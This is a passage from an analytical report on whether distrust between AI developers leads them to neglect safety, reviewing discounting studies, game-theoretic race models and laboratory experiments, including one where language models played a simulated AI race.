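Children's expectations about how long they would have to wait may also help to explain the results of Kidd and colleagues. The researcher had earlier left the children to look for art supplies. Those she let down by returning without the supplies later waited for the marshmallow only a little longer than that first absence, and some may have given up because she seemed overdue. But she had been gone just as long for the children whose supplies she did bring, and most of them waited much longer for the marshmallow. Timing could therefore explain the difference between the groups only in combination with doubt about her promise.

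Time can strengthen or weaken trust in a promise, depending on what was promised. A rival's pledge not to release a dangerous model becomes more believable with each year the rival keeps it. But if a government promises a safety law and years pass without one, a company that was holding back in expectation of the law might reasonably trust the promise less each year and eventually stop holding back.

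### Uncertain value and misplaced trust

Even a promise that is certain to be kept can lose value if nobody knows what the reward will be worth. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, in three experiments with 158 people. In the second experiment, participants chose between selling a product now for a fixed price and selling it at the market price up to 17 weeks later. One product's market price stayed at £25, while another's varied randomly around the same expected price. Participants discounted the product with the varying price more steeply, especially if they disliked risk and had noticed that its price was harder to predict.

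A developer can face this problem even with a government it trusts. The government may well pass the rules it promised, but the company can't know years ahead whether those rules will reward careful developers or only add paperwork.

Dislike of risk can also make people look more patient. It does so in Cavatorta and Groom's model because the doubtful payment shrinks over time instead of moving up and down around a fixed average. Someone who cares most about the first few pounds loses relatively little when a large payment gets smaller.

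Trusting too much also leads to worse results. In *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, Burk and Averbeck (2023) simulated a patient and an impulsive decision-maker, each choosing between a small reward now and a larger one several steps away that could be lost at any step. Both assumed the larger reward had a 99% chance of surviving each step, when the real chance was 55%. For a reward five steps away, they therefore expected a 95% chance of getting it, when the real chance was 5%. The patient decision-maker chose the later reward every time and earned less than the impulsive one.

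When Burk and Averbeck reversed the error, so that both expected 55% and the real chance was 99%, the patient one earned more. The effect came mainly from the gap between expectation and reality. Impatience was useful as a crude correction for misplaced trust, and a developer with an accurate estimate of *p* wouldn't need it. (These were computer simulations, so they show which strategy pays, not what people do.)

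Mitra and Srivastava (2025), in *Perceived temporal distortions may explain the effect of precarity on intertemporal choices*, propose instead that people turn to quick rewards after a financial shock because the wait for later ones feels longer. In the formula 1/(1 + *kt*), the discount rate *k* and the delay *t* appear only multiplied together, so a delay that feels twice as long has the same effect as a discount rate twice as high, and choices alone can't show which has changed.

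Mitra and Srivastava reanalysed five studies of shocks such as droughts and lost income. In four of them, delays that felt 6% to 54% longer would account for the results. In the fifth, delays would have to feel more than four times as long. They point out that surprising images and sounds seem to last 5% to 35% longer than expected ones, but those experiments involve very short durations and are weak evidence about a wait of several months. A stretched sense of time also more plausibly explains the choices of a worried farmer or a four-year-old than those of a board that plans by calendar.

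### From a child to a company

The formula can be applied to a company as easily as to a child, but it leaves out several ways in which they differ. None of these experiments involved companies, so the comparison rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

An AI developer can often influence whether others keep their word, unlike a child who is waiting for an adult to come back with a marshmallow. It can let rivals inspect its safety work or support the law it is waiting for, or it can race ahead and give everyone else a reason to drop their pledges. The relevant *p* is therefore the chance that others will keep their promises if the developer itself holds back.

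Suppose that, judging by their record, rivals have a 0.50 chance of keeping their promise, but the company's own visible restraint would raise this to 0.65. If waiting is rational only when the chance is at least 0.58, the company should wait. If it looks only at the record, it will wrongly decide not to, and may then help cause the broken promises it expected. How much its restraint would change a rival's behaviour depends on how the rival reasons in turn.

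People within a company may also differ in how much they trust a promise. If five directors put *p* at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, their average is 0.54, which is below the threshold, but three of the five would vote to wait. The same opinions can lead to either choice, depending on how the company makes decisions, including whether the most distrustful director has a veto. Impatience also varies, because a manager who expects to leave in two years has less reason to care about year five than a founder who plans to stay.

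Another difference is that a child who eats the marshmallow early bears the whole loss, while a company that causes a catastrophe bears only part of the loss, since it can't lose more than it owns.

The formula can include this if the company's share of the extra expected harm is subtracted from *A*. Suppose that taking the reward now adds an expected harm of 0.5, where the reward itself is worth 1. If the company bore all of that harm, its threshold would fall from 0.58 to 0.24. If it bore a tenth, the threshold would be 0.55. After two broken promises, with trust at 0.50, a company that bore all of the harm would not take the reward now, but one that bore a tenth would. In this example, distrust changes the second company's decision only because other people would bear most of the harm.

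Finally, a child who waits finds out within minutes whether waiting was worth it, while a developer that holds back may never know. If no disaster happens, its restraint may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. The developer can learn from experience whether others keep their promises, but it learns very little about how much *B* was worth.

A company that stops relying on a government after two broken promises won't find out first-hand whether the government would have kept a third, so its trust could stay at 0.50 long after the government has become reliable. Unlike the child, though, the company can watch how the government treats companies that are still waiting.

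## How distrust between rivals affects safety in models of a race

A rival's decisions depend on what it expects the developer to do. This report has so far left that out, treating the rival's reliability as a number that the developer estimates from the record. Game theory models this dependence by listing what each side gets from every combination of choices and then looking for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither side would do better by changing only its own choice.

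### One decision each

Suppose two developers each decide once whether to keep up their safety work or cut it to move faster. The table shows one developer's payoffs, using invented numbers, in two versions of the race. The versions differ only in what a developer gets by cutting safety work when its rival does not.

| Developer's choice | Rival stays safe | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe (both versions) | 4 | 0 |
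| Cut safety (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |
| Cut safety (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival stays safe. Staying safe then earns a developer 4*p* on average. In the assurance game, cutting safety earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Staying safe earns more when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. In the earlier example, two broken promises lowered a company's trust from 0.75 to 0.50, a drop that would make the company cut safety in this game.

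In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that thinks its rival will stay safe with probability *p* gets 2 + 3*p* by cutting safety and 4*p* by staying safe, so cutting is better at every value of *p*. Even a developer certain that its rival will stay safe gets 5 by cutting and only 4 by staying safe. When each side decides only once, distrust can therefore cause defection only in the assurance game.

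A developer in an assurance game may cut safety even when its rival is sincere. Suppose Company A is sure that Company B wants to stay safe, but thinks there is a 40% chance that B distrusts A and will therefore cut safety. A then puts the chance of B staying safe at 60%, which is below the 2/3 threshold, so A cuts. If B reasons the same way about A, each gets 2 instead of 4, although neither set out to take advantage of the other. To prevent this, a promise between them has to convince each company that the other believes it.

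### How the danger changes the game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the payoffs from a few assumptions about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds it, there is a chance *m* of a catastrophe in which both sides lose *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

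Building while the other side pauses is then worthwhile when (1 − *m*)*W* is greater than *mD*. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when *m* is below 10% and an assurance game when *m* is above 10%. The post concludes that above this point an agreement not to build is feasible in principle, and that the main difficulty is assuring each side that the other will comply.

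Under the same payoffs, pausing is the better choice when each side's trust in the other exceeds (1 − *m*)*W*/(*mD*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side must be 90% sure that the other will pause when *m* is 11%, 63% sure when it is 15%, and 26% sure when it is 30%. A little distrust can therefore break an agreement that is barely feasible, but an agreement made under greater danger can survive a good deal of it.

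The post points out that a greater fear of losing never turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but does raise the trust required. When *m* is 20%, each side has to be 44% sure that the other will cooperate if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 62% sure if losing is three times as bad.

*W* and *D* are each side's own valuations. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, it might count the loss from a catastrophe as no larger than the gain from winning. For that company, the race is a prisoner's dilemma unless the chance of catastrophe is above 50%, so below that level, more trust would not persuade it to pause.

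### Many decisions in a row

Developers release one model after another, so if one cuts safety now, its rival may react in the next round. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs still apply, and both developers stay safe until one cuts safety, after which both cut it in every later round. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one, which is below 1 because developers are impatient and there may not be a next round.

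Cutting gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Cooperation holds if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

where *T* is the payoff for cutting alone, *R* the payoff when both stay safe, and *P* the payoff when both cut. With these numbers δ has to be at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3.

An arrangement like this can end without anyone cheating, perhaps because a new company enters the race or a government withdraws its support. If it lapses with probability *h* each round, the developers expect less future cooperation, and δ(1 − *h*) must reach the same threshold of 1/3. With δ at 0.4, cooperation fails once *h* exceeds 1/6. Both developers then cut safety today, although neither has broken a promise. A more patient pair with δ at 0.9 would keep cooperating until the chance of a lapse exceeded about 63% each round.

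Cheating may also go unnoticed. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves that if a rival detects a cut with probability ψ, this arrangement holds when (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*) ≤ δψ(*R* − *P*). With δ at 0.4, a rival has to detect at least three cuts in four for the arrangement to hold. Dasdan also shows that no other arrangement based on public information sustains permanent cooperation better, unless it can leave a cheat worse off than an ordinary race would. The proof assumes no false alarms, but a real monitoring system might raise one and set two honest developers racing.

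In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike a single one, a developer's best choice can depend on how much it trusts its rival. Suppose cheating is always visible, the arrangement never lapses, and the rival either follows the same rule or cuts safety every time. An impatient developer, with δ at 0.4, does better by following the rule only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will follow it too. For a patient developer, with δ at 0.9, 11% is enough, because the loss from one bad round is small compared with the gain from a long period of cooperation.

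But patience does not help if a single round may settle the race. If each round has a 70% chance of giving one developer an unbeatable lead, δ cannot be more than 0.3, and cooperation fails however much the developers care about the future.

### When teams know each other's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams choose how much safety to give up, not just whether to give it up. The model has five steps.

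1. Each of *n* teams gets a random level of capability between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others.

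Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, skill matters more than cutting safety. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also reduces the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

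Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
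| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know everyone's capability take the biggest risks when their capabilities are close. Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could overtake it by dropping just below 0.5, and would prefer an almost even chance of success to certain failure. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, so that the second team would have to give up all safety to win. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

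A team that knows only its own capability doesn't know whether anyone is close behind. It takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, so private knowledge is usually safer than public knowledge. The bottom row is an exception. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, many teams count as weak, and it is safer for them to see that a rival is far behind.

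These results don't mean that developers should stop checking one another's promises. Teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, not whether they are keeping their word, and they can't respond after seeing what a rival does. Enmity also differs from distrust, since a developer may doubt that its rival will keep a safety pledge without minding if the rival succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues suggest, however, that building trust between teams could reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in their model.

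### When developers can slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The state of the race consists of each firm's capability and a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, it creates a hazard of catastrophe that stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

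Two equally capable firms that follow what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile behave as follows:

- Below the threshold, both race up to it.
- At the threshold, both advance at its speed, *g*.
- A little above it, both pause until safety catches up.
- Far above it, both race, because the wait would be long and dangerous and would cost too much growth.

A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether and when to slow down.

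Whether firms will pace depends on the danger and on how progress affects profits. Each firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may rise. They find two cutoffs.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the effective hazard is lower than this, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the firms can't sustain pacing. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. When the effective hazard is higher than (1 − *g*)α, racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium.

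With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader paces until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow. Racing from the start earns 0.3448, about 1.5% more, which is enough to make the leader race.

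The range in which expectations matter is (1 − *g*)β wide. It would disappear if firms lost nothing from their rivals' progress. Faster safety progress narrows the range and lowers both cutoffs, so the firms can sustain pacing at lower levels of danger. Greater patience also favours pacing, but only if the hazard grows as capabilities pull further ahead of safety. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

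### Hidden progress and slow news

Companies often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time until it deploys the result. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret. Once its rival finds out, both race at full speed, so the rival can never close the gap.

Hidden progress matters most between the two cutoffs, where pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same values of α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. (In one unit, a racing firm would raise its profits about sevenfold if its rival stood still.) Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible with any lag, and below the lower cutoff it is impossible with any lag. Racing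 is also an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

Secrecy reduces risk in *Racing to the Precipice* but increases it in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to what they learn about their rivals. A firm has less to gain from racing if it expects its rival to notice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay before rivals notice by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

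*Racing to Ruin* models trust directly. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or a type that will never stop racing. Stopping is permanent, and news of it reaches the other firm after a random delay. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

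This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that distrust leads developers to neglect safety, but the firms may need surprisingly little trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the boundary between low and intermediate trust can be as low as about a 7% chance that the rival is rational. The example assumes that racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average and that stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing forever. The 7% depends on those assumptions and isn't an estimate of how much trust real companies need.

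Faster news can also make cooperation harder before making it easier. Suppose trust in the same example is about 8%. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.56 units, a firm does better by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that a much larger improvement would support.

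### When the first deployment ends the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race that ends as soon as one side deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan takes to mean AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *s* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *f*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each side *D*. The payoffs are:

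Leader: (1 − *f*)*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *fsV* − (1 − *s*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *s*)*D*, is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*f*)*s*), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose *I* = 1, *s* = 0.5, *D* = 10 and the winner takes everything, so *f* = 0. A developer would rather lead than follow once *V* is above 2, but deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 12. Between 2 and 12, both developers try to deploy first even though they expect a net loss from deploying. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Increasing *D* to 100 raises the upper end to 102 and leaves the lower end at 2.

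In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that firms may race to an outcome with a negative expected value. In their model, this happens once the market is large enough.

Tan's cancellation assumes that if a developer holds back, it becomes the follower, and its rival deploys instead and exposes it to the same catastrophe. If there is a chance *p* that the rival would hold back too, and nothing would then happen to either side, deploying beats waiting only when *V* is above (*I* + *p*(1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. The danger therefore affects the decision in proportion to *p*, the developer's trust that its rival would also hold back.

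| Chance that the rival also holds back | Deploy above this value if *D* = 10 | Deploy above this value if *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 52 |
| 1 | 12 | 102 |

The top row is Tan's model, in which developers do not trust each other at all. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In the RAND model the players choose before the race begins, while in Tan's the rival is already accelerating.

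Developers may also distrust a rival's competence. If a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.50 and its rival's with probability 0.45, the value above which it prefers to lead falls from 2 to 1 when *D* is 10. When *D* is 20 it falls to zero, so the developer would deploy an AGI worth nothing to keep its rival from going first. In this case a greater danger speeds up the race, and a rival's promise to be careful wouldn't help unless the developer also believed the rival was able to keep it.

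Tan argues that verification would make the early part of the race more stable. If inspections showed that a rival was years away from deploying anything, the leader could safely wait until deployment had a positive expected value. Near the end, the same inspections might reveal to a lagging developer that its rival was about to deploy. The lagging developer might then rush out an unsafe system first, because it would gain nothing from second place.

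Tan's equations don't include monitoring, so this part of the argument is only verbal, but it is plausible if one deployment does end the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, monitoring works because a cheated firm can race in response. A firm can't do that once a rival has won outright. The incentive to sprint weakens if second place is worth something. If the follower kept 40% of the value in Tan's example, developers would prefer leading to following only when *V* was above 10, rather than above 2.

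### Safety spending and the number of rivals

Most of these models are about speed more than spending. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, and no firm pays for the increase. The model can explain why distrustful firms refuse to slow down, but not why one would cut its budget for safety research. In Tan's model, safety improves with the time spent on research before deployment, so a developer gives up safety by deploying early.

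Armstrong and colleagues come closer to the question of investment, because the teams in their model give up safety to gain speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model investment directly, with firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed. But in the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Tan, and Fudenberg and Koh, one developer's safety work doesn't make another's AI safer. These models therefore can't show how often trust would lead a developer to save money by relying on its rivals' safety research.

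Fudenberg and Koh and Tan also model only two players, and adding rivals can change the result greatly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with μ = 2, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

Having more rivals also makes trust harder. In the assurance game at the start, a developer needed to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would stay safe before doing so itself. Suppose it now has four rivals, and safety is worthwhile only if all of them stay safe. If it is 90% sure of each, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four stay safe is about 66%, just below the two-thirds it needs.

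## What people do when promises and races are tested in the laboratory

People playing a prisoner's dilemma for real money often cooperate, even when they play only once, and they often take promises seriously even when there is no penalty for breaking them. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that assuming pure self-interest was usually a poor way to predict what people did, and worst for predicting the effect of letting them talk.

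Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation in social dilemmas, which are situations, like the prisoner's dilemma, that set individual gain against joint gain. Communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.01), so the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than roughly 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46).

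For comparison, the meta-analysis *Reward, punishment, and cooperation* reports an effect of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. The experiments differ too much for an exact ranking, but talk clearly has some value even when it isn't binding.

### Why talking helps

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to find out which part of a conversation makes people cooperate. Pairs of strangers in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each got 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the other got nothing.

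In an experiment by He and colleagues, 21% of players cooperated when they chose before meeting. Meeting in silence for ten seconds made little difference. When pairs talked for two minutes but could not make promises, 43% of players cooperated, and 77% did when they could talk freely. The researchers attribute about three quarters of the 56-point gain from free conversation to people working out whether the other player was cooperative. They attribute the rest to promises, which bind people who dislike breaking their word.

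Working out what the other player is like matters because many people are conditional cooperators, willing to cooperate if they expect the other side to. Work by Fischbacher and colleagues has been cited for the finding that a very large fraction of people behave this way. When two conditional cooperators play a prisoner's dilemma for money, their actual preferences make it an assurance game, in which each prefers to cooperate if the other does. Distrust can therefore make them defect even when they play only once. Balliet and Van Lange found, across 212 effect sizes, that trust and cooperation are more closely linked when self-interest and the joint interest conflict more.

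This means the claim about AI developers could hold in more situations, but only if companies are conditional cooperators too. A chief executive may be one, but shareholders who consider only financial returns may not be.

### What a promise adds

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises in a trust game. One player decides whether to rely on a partner, who can then share the proceeds or keep most of them. The partner could send a message first. Players in both roles cooperated more than twice as often when the partner had promised to cooperate.

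Fear of being found out doesn't explain this. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure designed to remove worries about reputation. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, concludes that people prefer to keep promises for its own sake.

But the wording matters a great deal. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced free-form messages with a standard promise that the partner could send or not, and people behaved much as they did with no messages. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* suggests that promises may reveal good intentions more than they create them. Partners who promised were more trustworthy even when nobody received the message, but partners who had no chance to promise were no less trustworthy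 on average.

If that is right, rivals learn something from a voluntary pledge only when untrustworthy companies decline to make it, so they would learn very little from a standard text that every company signs.

### When promises wear off

A short delay alone does not seem to weaken promises much. In a trust game where partners made their decision three weeks after communicating, the messages raised cooperation as much as they did without a delay. Promises work less well when people have to keep them repeatedly.

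In *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Goeschl and Soldà (2023) had the Paris climate agreement in mind when they tested pledges online with about 800 Americans. Groups of three shared a pool of 60 tokens, from which each member could take up to 20. A token was worth 10 cents to whoever took it and 5 cents to every member if it stayed in the pool, so the group earned most by taking nothing. In each of five rounds, members announced how much they would take and then were free to take a different amount.

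One member of each group had earlier promised to cooperate in a trust game and then either kept or broken that promise. Promise-breakers later took an average of 3.06 tokens more than they pledged, and promise-keepers took 1.74 more. The two types were about equally honest in the early rounds, but in the last two the breakers exceeded their pledges by 4.07 tokens and the keepers by 1.85, so early honesty was little guide to who would keep their promises later.

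Goeschl and Soldà told some three-person groups whether one member had kept his promise, and didn't tell others. When he had kept it, his two partners took 11.84 tokens each per round if they knew and 14.24 if they didn't. When he had broken it, they took about 16 each whether or not they knew.

A good record helped and a bad one did no detectable harm, the reverse of what Michaelson and colleagues found when adults chose between imaginary payments. Chance may be part of the reason, since only 26 groups knew they had a promise-breaker. People's initial expectations may also matter. Players who knew nothing about their partner were already taking most of what they could, so learning of a broken promise could hardly make things worse. If AI developers already assume the worst of one another, another broken pledge might change little, while a well-documented record of keeping pledges could change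 a lot.

### An AI race between paid volunteers

Unlike those experiments, the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) involved a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired each with a stranger. Each player acted for a company competing for technological supremacy and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half.

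The choices also earned points straight away:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected total of nine. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Players could see each other's past choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, but could not communicate.

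Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Unsafe always earns more within a round, and two Unsafe players even earn more than two Safe ones, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. The setback changes this over the whole race. For players who stick to one choice throughout, the formulas that Fernández Domingos and Han give produce these expected totals:

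| Player's choice throughout | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, as in an assurance game. At 60%, Safe is the better choice if the player thinks there is at least a 68% chance that the rival will choose Safe. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

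(Players could of course switch between rounds, which makes safety harder to sustain. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize, with a setback risk of about 7% even in the 60% group.)

### Predictions that failed

The data did not support either of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting it. They had expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They had also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

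After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The trust they needed in their rivals fell from 68% in the first group to 3% in the second, so players were either not weighing up how far to trust their rivals or doing it badly.

The figure in the 10% group was higher, at 64.0%, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first players behaved. It also had a larger share of South Africans, about 69%, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the risk level no longer made a significant difference.

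### What went with unsafe choices

After the data supported neither prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Every finding in the paper's title comes from this exploratory search, as they acknowledge. They also warn that the patterns are associations and do not prove that one round's choice caused the next.

The strongest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In a regression that controlled for race position and the player's own earlier choices, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. This fits other research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette in which the strategies people seem to use most often include ones like tit for tat, where a player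 copies the other's last move.

Even this result depends on the method. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows some pairs to be generally less safe than others. In that analysis, the association was less than half as strong as in the comparable main regression and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, but this association became only marginally significant once the regression included the rival's last move and race position.

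The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The expected effect appears only when the regression lets the importance of race position vary with what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following:

| Previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe, for each extra step ahead |
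|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival Unsafe | 7% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

Only the top row clearly fits a fear of falling behind, and its coefficient was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when the researchers left out the first-round choice. In the rows where the player had just chosen Unsafe, players who were further *ahead* were more likely to choose it again.

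### An unreliable rival or a losing position

For the claim about AI developers, it matters whether players chose Unsafe because they had stopped trusting the rival or because they were losing. The design makes these two reasons very hard to separate. Everybody started level, and each Unsafe choice was worth an extra half step, so a player could fall behind only if the rival chose Unsafe more often. A player two steps behind faced a rival who had chosen Unsafe four more times than they had.

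The regressions help somewhat, because they estimate the effect of the rival's last move while holding race position fixed. They suggest that players responded to the rival's conduct. But they can't show that unreliability mattered, because nobody in this experiment had promised anything. A player who copied an Unsafe rival may have expected the rival to play Unsafe again, but may also have wanted to get even or thought the rival had found the better strategy.

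In the 10% group, Unsafe earned more points whatever the rival did, at least for players who stuck to one choice. Players there who were thinking only about trust and points should therefore have given less weight to the rival's last move. The published regressions combine all three groups, so they do not show whether this happened. The researchers also asked players afterwards whether they had expected the rival to choose Safe, but are leaving the written answers out of the public data.

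A better test would randomly give one player in each pair a head start and let some pairs exchange pledges before the race. Some players would then be behind a rival who had kept every promise, and others would be ahead of a rival who had just broken a promise. Until someone runs that test, the existing experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people in a race tend to respond to a rival's unsafe conduct by acting unsafely themselves.

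### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put AI language models through the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). They compared 340 of the human players with seven models, mostly small, cheap versions, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

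OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but its choices were less closely tied to the rival's last move. In a statistical model that Pham and colleagues trained to predict each player's next choice, that move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Each model also played much more uniformly than people did. A computer sorted the opening rounds into eleven typical patterns of play, and people showed all eleven. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns. The model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%. This is sensible if the rival can be trusted, and a copy of the same model is unusually predictable.

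The instructions given to a model could outweigh every other factor. Describing its company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played.

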